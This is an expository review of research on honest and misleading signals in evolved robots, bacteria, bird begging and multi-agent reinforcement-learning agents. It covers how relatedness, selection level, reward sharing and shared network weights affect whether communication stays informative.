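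Exact cancellation of this kind occurs in detailed models. *Sex-biased demography modulates male harm across the genome* examines how far evolution restrains males from harming the females they live among. When animals stay closer to their birthplace, neighbours are more closely related, which should favour restraint, but in the basic model the added competition between relatives exactly offsets this. Evolution favours less harm once adults can survive from one generation to the next, because survival raises relatedness without increasing competition between relatives.

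*Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* lists other ways theorists have separated the two effects, starting from an influential analysis by Taylor. Groups may grow or spread into empty sites. Relatives may also move away together, which keeps them close to each other and reduces competition at home.

Selection within groups has the same effect on artificial agents. Even with a reward weight of ⅓, helping a partner is risky if the experimenter keeps only the higher scorer of the two. Experimenters who evolve signalling robots must therefore choose separately how closely related group members are and whether those members compete with each other or with other groups.

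## Signals evolved in simulated agents and robots, 1991 to 2012

The first researchers to evolve signals on a computer rewarded the sender for the receiver's success. In 1991 Werner and Dyer simulated females that could see but not move and males that could move but not see. The two types evolved signals that helped them find each other, as expected when every meeting counted as a success for both. Mitri (2009) reviews this and other early simulations in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*.

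Ackley and Littman's *Altruism in the Evolution of Communication* (1994) removed that reward. According to Tal's (1998) seminar summary, an agent in this simulation gained nothing tangible by speaking truthfully, yet effective communication evolved. Ackley and Littman used kinship to explain why a code that helps only the hearer would evolve. Signals travelled about as far as agents looked for mates, so the hearers were often the sender's relatives. Oliphant found something similar in 1996 with agents on a grid whose offspring settled close to their parents.

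Di Paolo objected in 1999 that the grid's spatial layout could have produced the same result through effects other than kinship. The competition between neighbouring relatives described earlier can also cancel the effect of kinship. *Conditions Enabling the Evolution* (2001) is ambiguous in the same way, because it found that signalling evolved more easily when parents and offspring both came from one neighbourhood. Mirolli and Parisi got closer to a proper test in 2005. Their agents could tell each other which objects were edible or poisonous, and the agents' language improved as the researchers raised the chance that an agent was talking to a sibling. Mitri points out, though, that Mirolli and Parisi did no statistical analysis, and that sending a signal did not reduce the sender's fitness, so the communication was not really altruistic.

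### Four ways to breed a robot

*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) varied relatedness directly and used a task in which a sender could lose by signalling. It simulated groups of ten small robots in a 3-metre square arena, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. Twenty times a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Each group had ten one-minute trials.

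Every robot also had a ring of lights that could shine blue and a camera that saw red and blue in all directions. Shining the light used no energy, but if it attracted other robots to the food, the signaling robot could lose its own place there. Only eight of the ten robots fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away from it.

The controller was a neural network with ten inputs, three outputs and no layers in between. Two outputs drove the robot's tracks and the third switched its blue light on or off. The robot's genome listed the 30 connection strengths. These started out random, so the first robots couldn't steer towards food and their light had no established meaning.

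Each generation consisted of 100 colonies. The experimenters selected a fifth of the robots, mutated and sometimes recombined their genomes, and repeated this for 500 generations. They made two choices independently:

- Relatedness was either 1, with ten clones in each colony, or 0, with ten robots thrown together at random.
- Selection picked either the 200 robots with the best individual scores or all 200 robots from the 20 colonies with the best average scores.

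Floreano and colleagues ran each of the four resulting treatments 20 times, starting from new random genomes each time. As controls, they also ran all four with the blue lights disabled from the first generation, so the robots had all 500 generations to adapt to having no communication channel.

| Colony members | Selection of | Score with lights disabled | Effect of working lights |
|---|---|---|---|
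| Clones | Colonies | Highest | Higher score |
| Clones | Individuals | Middle | Higher score |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Lowest | Higher score |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Middle | Lower score |

Mitri reports that working lights raised the average score by 7% to 17% in the first three treatments and lowered it by 4.7% in the last.

Either genetic relatedness or colony-level selection was enough for honest signals to evolve, and which one it was made little difference. In a colony of clones, a robot that loses its place at the food loses it to another with the same genome. When the experimenters select whole colonies, only the colony's average score counts, whichever robot eats. Only in the last treatment, which had neither condition, does a robot that reveals the food help its competitors and get nothing back.

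At the end, the researchers loaded evolved genomes into physical robots, which behaved as they had in the simulation.

### Colony selection is a poor judge of foragers

Selecting whole groups had a disadvantage unrelated to communication. In the controls, where the lights were disabled, unrelated robots selected by colony did significantly worse than robots in any other treatment. Floreano and colleagues attribute this to differences in selection efficiency among the four treatments.

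A rough calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the scores of unrelated robots vary independently around the mean in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best fifth of individuals then score about $1.4\sigma$ above the mean. The averages of ten-robot colonies vary much less, with a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{10}$, so the robots in the best fifth of colonies score on average only

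$$\frac{1.4\,\sigma}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 0.44\,\sigma$$

above the mean. Colony selection therefore gets less than a third of the improvement in each round. It copies a bad forager that happened to have nine good companions, and discards an excellent one that landed in a bad colony. (Training a team on one shared reward raises a similar problem of credit assignment.)

When all ten robots in a colony carry the same genome, the colony's score averages ten measurements of that genome, which reduces the effect of luck. This is probably why clones selected by colony did best.

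One therefore has to judge the value of signalling by comparing each treatment with its own controls, not by comparing final scores across treatments. Unrelated robots selected by colony benefited from their lights, but they started from a much lower baseline.

### Two codes for one arena

Cloned robots selected by colony evolved two different codes. They lit up blue mostly near the food in 12 of the 20 populations and mostly near the poison in the other eight. Receivers evolved to match, approaching blue light in all 12 populations with a food code and avoiding it in seven of the eight with a poison code.

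The pairing of signals with states affected performance here, unlike in Lewis's abstract game. Populations with the food code scored 259.6 on average, about 32% higher than the 197.0 of those with the poison code. Floreano and colleagues suggest two reasons. A robot can keep signalling for as long as it feeds, whereas a robot at the poison has good reason to leave. Feeding robots also block the red light of the food from view, but their own blue light remains visible.

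Yet no population with the poison code switched to the better one during the last 200 generations. Robots with the poison code light up at the poison and drive away from blue. A mutation that made them light up at the food instead would drive other robots away from the food, and one that made them approach blue would gather them at the poison. Either change alone lowers the score, so selection removes it before the other can appear. Bad codes, like babbling, are therefore possible even when sender and receiver fully share the same interests, and a population can get stuck in one permanently.

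How firmly a population gets stuck with a code seems to depend on how much its robots rely on it. Under colony selection, clones with a poison code signalled 82.3% of the time when they detected poison, compared with 18.3% for clones selected individually and 24.0% for unrelated robots selected by colony. Across the latter two treatments, four populations switched from the poison code to the food code during the last 200 generations. Presumably they had less to lose by switching, although four cases are limited evidence.

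The same constraint applies to animals. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation in animal communication* stresses that selection can work only with the features a species already has, so its evolutionary history limits which new signals it can evolve. Floreano and colleagues compare their two codes to the dialects of the honeybee dance.

### A light that led away from the food

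Unrelated robots selected individually tended to light up away from the food in all 20 populations. In 17 of those populations, receivers were still attracted to the light, though one would expect them to ignore or avoid it.

Floreano and colleagues traced this to an accident early in evolution. The first robots flashed blue light at random. Once robots had evolved to find the food and stay there, they crowded around it, and their combined flashing made the area brighter. Blue light therefore indicated where the food was, although no robot had evolved to signal it. Biologists call this a cue, meaning information that an animal gives off as a by-product of doing something else. Robots that approached blue light found the food sooner, so attraction to blue spread. After that, a robot could gain by staying dark at the food and shining elsewhere, because this drew competitors away.

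The researchers tested the first part of this explanation by forcing robots to flash at random throughout, and these robots did evolve to approach blue light. The second part is consistent with the significant decline in attraction to blue over the last 200 generations, which would be expected if following the light had stopped being worthwhile.

The cue gave receivers a reason to respond before senders began signaling, which explains how a misleading signal can get started. Without it, receivers whose interests conflicted with the senders' would never have evolved to respond, and senders would have had nothing to exploit. Something similar may have happened in birds that feign injury to lead predators away from their young. Mitri describes the usual explanation, in which predators already attacked birds that looked injured, and parents evolved to take advantage of that.

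### Going dark at the food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) followed the unrelated, individually selected robots generation by generation and reached a somewhat different conclusion about them.

They needed a measure of how much the blue light revealed. At each moment before a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its field of view from brightest to darkest in blue, and noted which one contained the food. Let $p_1$ be the share of moments in which the food was in the brightest quarter, $p_2$ the share for the second brightest, and so on. If blue light reveals nothing, all four shares are ¼. The index measures how far the shares are from that:

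$$I=\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}},\qquad H=-\sum_{q=1}^{4}p_q\ln p_q,\qquad H_{\max}=\ln 4$$

The measure ranges from 0, when the light gives no information about where the food is, to 1, when the food is always in the quarter with the same brightness rank. It would also be 1 if the food were always in the darkest quarter, just as a sender who is wrong every day still conveys a full bit.

When the robots could evolve their own use of the light, the index rose at first, as crowds formed at the food, and peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. An index of 0.12 would result if the food were in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and equally often in each of the others, so a robot could do much better by following the light than by choosing a direction at random.

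The robots then began to light up less everywhere, but especially at the food, and from about generation 52 they were less likely to light up there than at the poison. The index fell steeply until generation 46. From generation 23 on, it stayed below its level in the populations that Mitri and colleagues had forced to flash at random.

But it never reached zero, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end of the experiment. To measure attraction, the researchers repeatedly placed a robot near a stationary, lit one and subtracted the share of retreats from the share of approaches. The result averaged 0.06 from generation 36 on, compared with 0.2 among robots that flashed at random.

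Mitri and colleagues argue that selection did not eliminate shining at the food because concealment becomes less useful as it spreads. When blue light is informative, robots rush towards it, so a robot that shines at the food soon attracts others. As robots shine less at the food, the light becomes less informative and others respond to it less. Shining there then does a robot little harm, so selection against it weakens until it is only just strong enough to remove the new mutants that do it. The direct evidence for this feedback is modest. Selection against shining at the food was stronger when attraction to the light was stronger, but the average correlation was only 0.13 (where 1 would be a perfect match), and it was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

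When the mutation rate was cut to a hundredth from generation 250 on, robots shone at the food a third less often, which is consistent with the idea that mutation keeps them signalling there. But their light gave no less information about where the food was. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots had also become better foragers, so more of them gathered at the food, and this made up for each one shining less often. A sender therefore can't fully control what it reveals as long as its other behaviour also gives information away.

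Weak selection also left the robots very different from one another. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up at the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third were repelled by blue light. An observer who sampled only a few could easily conclude that the robots were honest, or that they had no code at all.

The 2007 paper called this deception, but Mitri later concluded in her thesis that the robots were concealing information rather than deceiving each other. Her description fits the measurements better, because blue light was still a weak sign of food on average and so wasn't systematically false. It is also hard to say what would count as a false light, since the light became useful through random flashing, not through any period when sender and receiver had the same interests.

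Robots that merely hid information should have done no worse than robots with no lights, but they did worse. Mitri found that 2.3% of the robots responded to blue light in an extreme way, mostly with very strong attraction or repulsion, and scored close to zero. She considers this enough to account for the loss, but it may not be. If all the other robots had scored as well as the best group, at 0.29, these failures would have lowered the average by only about 2%, less than half of the 4.7% loss.

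### Five degrees of relatedness

Most animals live in groups that fall between the extremes of clones and unrelated individuals, so Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, tested five levels of relatedness, with 30 populations at each. They used groups of eight robots, a food source with room for six, and individual selection throughout.

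They defined relatedness as the chance that a receiver is the signaller's clone, and set it by mixing clones in different proportions. For example, in a group of six clones and two robots unrelated to them or to each other, there are $8\times7=56$ ways to pick a signaller and a receiver. The two are clones in $6\times5=30$ of these, so relatedness is $30/56\approx0.54$. It is 0.25 in a group made up of three sets of clones, with 3, 3 and 2 robots, and 0.75 in a group of seven clones and one unrelated robot.

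The experimenters ranked all 800 robots in a population together. Group members competed for space at the food, but nearly all of a robot's rivals for reproduction were in other groups. This kept the effect of relatedness from weakening as it does when relatives compete for the same breeding places.

They measured reliability with the earlier index but left out moments when a robot could see no blue light. This separates how informative a signal is from how often it is available, which the earlier index had mixed together.

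Reliability rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58 across the populations), and the robots' scores rose with reliability even more consistently (0.84). As relatedness increased, robots emitted more light at the food and less everywhere else. Scores improved with relatedness up to 0.75 but were no higher among clones, so a few unrelated robots in a group apparently did little to lower scores.

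The best control in this study used robots that could not see blue light, so their lights could evolve but couldn't affect other robots. Relatedness made no significant difference to the score among these blind robots, which shows that the advantage of relatives in the main experiment came from communication. Unrelated robots that could see did worse than blind ones. Their signals were also less reliable than the blind robots' accidental light, which was under no selection to hide information because no robot could see it.

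The same data show why the amount of signalling is a poor guide to its honesty. Biologists often have to use it as one, because they can count an animal's calls but can't easily measure what a listener learns from them. Among the robots, the total time spent shining had no significant relation to relatedness. Its relation to the score even changed direction, as the correlations for the three most telling levels show:

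| Relatedness | Amount of light and score | Reliability of light and score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.49 | not significant |
| 0.54 | not significant | above 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.88 | above 0.6 |

When the robots were clones, more light meant more robots at the food, but when they were unrelated, it meant more light in the wrong places. An observer could not have distinguished the two cases by counting flashes without knowing how related the robots were.

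Mitri and colleagues found the same ambiguity in other researchers' fieldwork. Barn swallow chicks beg less intensely among siblings than in mixed broods, while ground squirrels are more likely to give alarm calls among relatives. Biologists count both behaviours as honest. Whether honesty means signalling less or more depends on who benefits from the signal, since a begging chick takes food from its nestmates and a calling squirrel helps its neighbours.

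When the researchers deducted 0.04 points for each step a robot spent shining its light, the amount of light now rose with relatedness, and populations that signalled more scored higher at the three highest levels of relatedness. At relatedness of 0 and 0.25, populations that signalled more still scored lower. The deduction didn't change the overall pattern of reliability, so in this arena relatedness made signals reliable with or without it.

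### One crowded patch

All of these results come from one simple setup. The robots had 30 or 33 connection strengths, could not recognise each other, and remembered almost nothing beyond a brief trace of having touched food or poison. They could not reserve a signal for a particular teammate, remember who had misled them or retaliate. Their only conflict was over space at a single patch of food. Mitri suggests adding more patches. Robots might then do best to head for moderate light, which would suggest food that isn't yet overcrowded, and it's not clear what signalling code would evolve.

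At least one other task produced useful signals under a team score. Marocco and Nolfi (2006), in *Origins of Communication in Evolving Robots*, evolved teams of four identical robots that had to find two target areas and split equally between them. The team earned 0.25 for each robot in an area and lost 1 for each robot beyond the second in the same area. Each robot continuously emitted a signal, a number between 0 and 1, that others could detect up to a metre away. After 2,000 generations, teams solved the task in 67.5% of trials, compared with 36.7% for teams that had evolved without being able to detect signals.

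Marocco and Nolfi traced the ancestors of the most successful team and found that each signal depended on a behaviour that had evolved earlier. By generation 7, robots that found a target area could stay in it. A robot alone in an area gave a steady signal that tended to attract others, but the signal stopped as soon as another robot came into range, because the newcomer's signal disrupted it. By generation 14, approaching robots had fallen almost silent, so the first robot kept signalling and the second could follow. By generation 20, two robots in the same area, reacting to each other's signals, produced a new, fluctuating signal. This indicated that the area was full, which neither robot could detect directly by itself, and made a third robot less likely to join them.

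So the team score favoured silence in one situation and a warning in another, though the experimenters specified neither. But the team members were clones and the experimenters selected whole teams, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered or whether either alone would have been enough.

Individual selection doesn't always eliminate signalling. *Signalling and the Evolution of Cooperative Foraging in Dynamic Environments* (2011) simulated 512 foragers and selected them for their own food intake, minus a penalty for signalling. Signallers could still establish themselves under a range of conditions, provided there were enough of them at the start (most simulations began with eight). In the robots' arena, attracting others to the food harmed the robot that signalled, but where it does no such harm, foragers shouldn't be expected to stop signalling.

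### Bacteria and begging chicks

A similar experiment is possible with bacteria, though the conflict is of a different kind. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* cells release small signal molecules. When these build up, the cells make more of them, along with enzymes that digest food outside the cell. The signal thus indicates how crowded the surroundings are. Each cell uses its own resources to make signals and enzymes, but its neighbours share the digested food, so a cell can gain by contributing less than they do.

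Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling*, started with a single bacterial clone and let new mutations arise. They divided each population among ten tubes and started each tube with one, two or ten colonies, for high, middle or low relatedness. The food was mostly a protein that cells could use only with the help of enzymes. After a day of growth, they pooled the tubes and picked new founders at random, so tubes with more growth contributed more founders. They did this 20 times, or about 120 generations, with five populations per treatment.

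Signalling increased at high relatedness, stayed about the same at middle relatedness and declined at low relatedness. Enzyme production and growth followed the same pattern. The increase at high relatedness rules out the simpler explanation that signalling was declining everywhere, and only fell fastest at low relatedness because populations founded by more colonies have more variation for natural selection to act on.

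Bacteria from the low-relatedness populations also responded less when the researchers added synthetic signal. Signaling and response had declined together, as they had in the unrelated robots, which went dark while their attraction to blue light faded.

Theory had predicted that manipulation could evolve at intermediate relatedness. A cell might signal more while responding less, and so get its neighbours to make enzymes that it didn't make itself. Popat and colleagues showed that this strategy could benefit a cell. They mixed a few mutants that neither signalled nor responded into a normal population. The mutants already grew faster than their neighbours, and their advantage increased when the researchers added more signal. Yet no manipulators evolved, probably because the signal in this species stimulates its own production, so a cell that responds less also tends to signal less. The robots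 had separate connections for shining and steering, which made it easier for one to change without the other. Whether a conflict of interest leads to silence or manipulation may therefore depend on how the sender is built as well as on what it stands to gain.

In a fourth treatment, Popat and colleagues kept relatedness high but added so much synthetic signal to the tubes that its concentration no longer reflected the number of cells. These bacteria evolved to produce less signal of their own. Their shared interests did not preserve signalling once the added signal had made concentration uninformative.

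Others can exploit the signal itself, even without the shared enzymes. Mund, Diggle and Harrison (2017), in *The Fitness of Pseudomonas aeruginosa Quorum Sensing Signal Cheats*, grew *P. aeruginosa* on food that it digests inside the cell, a process the signal switches on. Mutants that made no signal used their neighbours' signals and outcompeted those neighbours.

The evidence from birds is weaker. In 2016 Caro, West and Griffin compared species by how closely chicks' begging matched their need, such as hunger. They reported that begging was less honest in species where chicks compete with more siblings, and where parents are less likely to breed together again, which makes future siblings less closely related. The second finding looked like the effect of relatedness that the theory predicts.

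Bebbington and Kingma (2017), in *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals in birds*, accept the first finding but not the second. They object to counting divorce, which made up about half of the measure. When one parent dies, a chick can expect half-siblings from the other, with a relatedness of ¼. But when parents separate, both can breed again, so the chick gets two sets of half-siblings. Genetically, these are worth $2\times\tfrac14$, the same as one set of full siblings at ½. Divorce therefore gives a chick no reason to beg less honestly.

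When they repeated the analysis for 63 species using only the parents' chances of survival, the effect disappeared. They also found that species with lasting pairs have smaller broods, so less competition in the nest could explain the original pattern. But parental survival is a very indirect measure of relatedness, and a comparison between species can't vary one factor while holding the others fixed, as Floreano's and Popat's experiments could. The bird data support the idea that competition makes signals less honest, but they don't yet show that kinship makes signals more honest.

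## Neural networks learn to talk for a shared reward, 2016 to 2019

Selection improves a signalling code by keeping the random mutations that help, which works better for a robot with 30 connection strengths than for a network with many thousands. Deep neural networks usually learn by gradient instead. The training program calculates how a small change to each connection strength, or weight, would affect the result, then shifts all the weights slightly to improve it. In 2016, two groups of researchers used gradients to train networks to invent codes, and both gave every agent the same reward.

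### Passing the listener's error to the speaker

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that each saw only part of the situation and could send each other a few bits. They point out that trial and error is a poor way to invent a code even when the agents share a reward, because a speaker whose useful message is misread becomes less likely to send it again.

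A small example in their paper shows how severe this problem can be. The speaker and listener each see a random digit, 0 or 1. The speaker sends one bit, and the listener then picks 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the sum of the two digits and the listener's choice is even, and loses 1 otherwise. The listener can choose correctly reliably only if it knows the speaker's digit. But before a code exists, the team wins half the time whatever the speaker sees and sends. Every message therefore earns an average reward of zero, which gives the speaker nothing to learn from.

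The researchers' first method, RIAL, has exactly this problem because it treats a message like any other act. Their second method, DIAL, gets around it by connecting the two networks during training. The message is then a real number $m$ that goes straight into the listener's network. The listener predicts the reward $Q$ for its chosen act and afterwards compares this with the actual reward $r$, which gives an error of $L=(r-Q)^2$. Since $Q$ depends on $m$, the program can calculate whether a slightly higher or lower message would have reduced the error, and it passes the answer back to the speaker's weights $\theta_S$:

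$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_S}=-2\,(r-Q)\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta_S}$$

In the digit example, these corrections depend on what the listener saw and did in each round, so they don't cancel out as the rewards do. After training, the agents go back to sending plain bits. To prepare for this, DIAL adds noise to the messages during training, which pushes them into two well-separated ranges that remain distinct when rounded to 0 or 1.

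One test was a riddle about prisoners in isolated cells. Each day a warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light bulb, which the prisoner can leave on or off. Whoever is in the room may announce that every prisoner has been there. The team earns 1 if that is true and loses 1 if it is false. With three prisoners, both methods found the best strategy within 5,000 episodes, and the agents learned to use the bulb to show whether one or two prisoners had visited. With four prisoners, DIAL did best when all the agents ran on one network, and RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. In a harder game, two agents had to tell each other which handwritten digit they saw, using four one-bit messages each. DIAL developed a binary code for the ten digits, while RIAL failed to learn.

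Passing the error back makes sense only if speaker and listener have the same reward. $L$ is the listener's error, so the update makes the listener better informed, and it reflects the speaker's payoff only because both receive the same $r$. If one trained the sales manager's network on the factory's error in this way, it would learn to report demand exactly, however large the manager's bias. An informative code learned by DIAL therefore doesn't show that the speaker gains by being informative.

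A designer can also use the same connection to train an agent on a different reward. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a cooperative team with a connected channel. They then replaced one member with an agent that maximised only its own reward, while keeping the others' weights fixed. The training program could calculate how each of the newcomer's messages would change the others' actions, and how those actions would change the newcomer's reward. Where agents competed for limited rewards, the newcomer learned to manipulate the others and did much better than the team. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) chose not to pass gradients between rivals because they considered it an unfair advantage for a sender to learn through the receiver's network.

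### Many agents as one network

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, took the connection further. In their system, CommNet, each of $J$ agents summarises its situation in a list of numbers $h_j$. At every communication step, it receives the average of the other agents' lists,

$$c_j=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j'\neq j}h_{j'}$$

and combines this with its own list to make a new one. All the agents use the same weights, and each receives the full team reward whatever it contributed. Sukhbaatar and his coauthors note that in this setting it makes no difference whether one thinks of separate agents or of parts of one large controller. Lazaridou and Baroni say much the same of continuous channels in general: the message is just another layer of a larger network, and it takes discrete symbols to keep the agents genuinely separate. Honesty is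 hardly an issue inside such a network. The layers of an image classifier also pass numbers to each other, and nobody worries that one layer is lying to the next.

In a simple test of CommNet, five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500 each had to pull one of five levers. The reward was proportional to the number of different levers pulled. Each agent saw only its own identity number, so it had to find out who else was playing. CommNet scored 0.94 out of 1 with reinforcement learning, compared with 0.59 for agents that couldn't communicate. This comparison slightly overstates CommNet's advantage, since five agents pulling levers at random would average 0.67.

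In a more demanding traffic simulation, up to ten cars crossed a junction, each seeing only its immediate surroundings, and a run failed if any two collided. With the best type of network, communication cut the failure rate from 9.4% to 1.6%. Most of the messages were close to zero, so the cars were nearly silent most of the time, even though they had no reason to hide anything. Sukhbaatar and his coauthors suggest that the cars may have stayed quiet because their messages were averaged together, which would make them hard to understand if all the cars talked at once.

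### Bargaining with and without a stake

These systems used only shared reward, so they couldn't show what difference it made. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* compared shared and individual reward in a two-agent bargaining game.

The agents divide a random pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has its own private value for each kind of item, from 0 to 10. They take turns, and on each turn an agent can make a proposal or end the game by accepting the other's latest one. An accepted proposal is binding, and each agent then scores the value of what it gets. If they run out of turns, or if the accepted proposal asks for more items than exist, both get nothing. The researchers drew the turn limit at random, between 4 and 10, because with a known limit one agent could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

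A proposal channel showed each agent the other's proposals, and a second channel carried cheap talk in strings of arbitrary symbols. The researchers opened either channel, both or neither. When the proposal channel was closed, agents still made proposals, but the other agent had to accept or reject them unseen.

Selfish agents learned from their own score, and "prosocial" agents from the sum of both scores. Every agent had its own network and learned by trial and error, without gradients passing through the channel. Here are the results over 20 training runs with different random seeds, as a share of the highest possible joint score:

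| Open channels | Selfish pairs | Pairs with summed reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cheap talk | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Cheap talk and proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Cheap talk didn't help selfish pairs. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol, and the agents alternated at random in taking all the items. To check for hidden content, the researchers trained a separate program to predict the agents' private values from the messages and the item pool. For selfish pairs, it predicted 21% and 25% of the two agents' values correctly, hardly better than the 20% it scored without the messages or the pool. For pairs with summed reward, it scored 81% for the agent that moved second and 26% for the one that moved first. One agent had become the speaker and the other the listener, although the game hadn't assigned these roles.

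In one of these games, the pool held four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. The first agent valued the strawberry at 9, and its partner valued it at 10. The first agent opened by proposing to keep the cherries and the strawberry. After a message from its partner, it proposed keeping only the cherries, which raised the joint score from 72 to 73, the maximum.

The researchers took their results to suggest that language can't emerge without cooperation. The guesses about private values do support a big difference between the two rewards, but the scores are weaker evidence. Cheap talk raised the joint score of prosocial pairs only from 0.95 to 0.99, whereas summing the reward without any communication raised it from 0.77 to 0.95. Cheap talk had little left to add because pairs can do well without communicating. By a rough calculation, they get about 0.93 of the maximum if the first agent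 keeps every kind of item it values at 5 or more and leaves the rest, and the second simply accepts. Cheap talk still removed four fifths of the remaining shortfall and made the results much more consistent.

"Cooperation is necessary" is also a broad conclusion from two settings of the reward weight, 0 and 1. In Sobel and Crawford's theory, information declines gradually as interests diverge, and an experiment at the two ends can't show where it runs out. Selfish pairs did use the proposal channel, which raised their joint score by about a tenth of the maximum, so they could learn from messages that were binding. The researchers themselves suspected that selfish agents might learn to use cheap talk if they met repeatedly and could punish a lie. (Noukhovitch and colleagues later argued that one of the selfish agents did better by keeping the other uninformed.)

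Both agents also need a stake in the joint score, because an agent that learns from the sum of both scores has no protection against a partner that learns only from its own. In a further experiment, one agent played against a community of ten, of which one or five were prosocial. When cheap talk was the only channel, a selfish agent got between 97% and 100% of its maximum possible score with prosocial partners.

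### A gate for staying silent

CommNet can't be used against rivals, because it sends every agent's internal state to everyone. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) made two changes to it in IC3Net, the system presented in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*. Each agent learned from its own reward, and each had a gate that it could open at every step to broadcast its internal state or close to send nothing. Agents learned to use the gate by trial and error.

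In the main test, predators with very limited vision searched a grid for a prey that couldn't move. The prey could only open or close its communication gate, and it earned a small reward for each step until a predator reached it. It shared the predators' network weights. In every version of the game, the prey learned to keep its gate closed. When each predator's reward rose with the number that reached the prey, the predators left their gates open nearly all the time. When a crowd reduced each predator's reward, they mostly kept their gates closed, opening them only while they were still searching.

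Individual reward seemed to help even when agents had no reason to withhold information. In a medium-sized traffic junction with all the communication gates fixed open, IC3Net succeeded in 89% of runs, compared with 54% for CommNet. Singh and his coauthors attribute this to easier credit assignment, since each car's reward reflected its own performance.

Noukhovitch and colleagues object that this is not evidence of communication between competitors. The opponents shared weights, and the version that Singh and his coauthors call mixed contains no real conflict. The competitive version is a cooperative search followed by a competitive phase, and what agents learn under competition is essentially not to communicate. These points seem right as far as they go. But the first of them makes the prey's silence more interesting, because it shows that running on the same network as one's opponents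 is no obstacle to withholding information from them. (The gate may also be less reliable than the original results suggest: *When to Communicate* (2026) found that IC3Net's agents communicated erratically during training.)

### Why shared weights are not relatedness

A short derivation shows that sharing one network's weights is not enough to make agents' signals reliable when each agent is rewarded individually. Such agents resemble the cloned robots, but the robots' relatedness of 1 was enough to make their signals reliable even when the experimenters selected individuals.

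Let two copies of a network play a game, and let $J_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ and $J_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ be their average payoffs when the first runs on weights $\theta_1$ and the second on $\theta_2$. In fact both run on the same weights, $\theta_1=\theta_2=\theta$. Under individual reward, training reinforces each copy's acts according to that copy's own payoff, so the update to the shared weights is

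$$g=\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial\theta_1}+\frac{\partial J_2}{\partial\theta_2}$$

The gradient of the summed payoff has two more terms:

$$\frac{d(J_1+J_2)}{d\theta}=g+\frac{\partial J_2}{\partial\theta_1}+\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial\theta_2}$$

These terms measure how each copy's actions affect the other copy's payoff, which is the effect a liar ignores. Adding the partner's payoff to the reward with weight $w$ restores the terms, multiplied by $w$, but sharing the network does not.

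In the example with two food sites, an agent eats eight units if it finds the food alone and six if both find it. Suppose one network plays both roles. As sender it plays the correct note with probability $p$ and the wrong one otherwise, and as receiver it still follows the note. The sender then gets $8-2p$ on average and the receiver gets $6p$. Their total of $8+4p$ is highest when the sender always tells the truth. But only the sender's payoff reinforces the choice of note, so training lowers $p$ and the network learns to mislead its own copy. As receiver, it then learns to ignore the note. If training settles at all, it settles on babbling, with an average of five units per agent instead of six. If the sender's reward also includes the receiver's payoff with weight $w$, its slope in $p$ is $-2+6w$, so training favors truth once $w$ exceeds one third, the same threshold as for agents with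 separate networks.

In *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) proved that updating a shared network on individual rewards amounts to picking one agent at random and improving its own reward while the others stay as they are. Under certain conditions, this leads to an equilibrium in which no agent can gain by changing alone, the same standard that applies to unrelated agents. Their model has no explicit messages, so applying the result to lying is an inference, though a message is only an act that another agent observes. By contrast, in Blumenkamp and Prorok's proof that a team can climb towards the highest summed payoff, the update credits every agent's acts with every agent's results.

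Experiments without messages are consistent with this. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents in games where individual and collective interests conflict, using one network for all the agents in a game. In one game, two agents, each with its own colour, collect coins. Any coin earns the collector 1, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour also reduces that agent's reward by 2. The average return was 39 with individual reward and 164 with a common reward, so under individual reward the network had learned to harm its own copy. When Guo and colleagues gave the agents separate networks, the learning curves were practically the same.

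Cloned robots are different because every member of a new colony gets the same genome before any of them is scored. A mutation that makes robots shine away from the food appears in all ten at once, so they mislead one another. In the notation above, selection compares $J_1(\theta',\theta')$ with $J_1(\theta,\theta)$, so the score already includes the effects of the partner's acts. The update for a shared network instead computes what one copy would gain if it alone changed, and then changes both.

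The result therefore depends on how the training procedure assigns credit, and some procedures do treat copies like clones. If the update counts the effect of both copies' acts on one agent's payoff, it includes the missing terms again. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) proves a result of this kind, in which self-play in a symmetric game is equivalent to sharing the reward. A channel that carries gradients can restore one of the terms, but only for messages. In IC3Net, as Singh and his coauthors describe it, an agent's reward trains the whole network behind its acts, including the part that encodes what other agents send it. The listener's payoff therefore helps shape the content of the messages, but only the speaker's payoff trains the gate, which may be why the prey learned to be silent rather than to send false directions.

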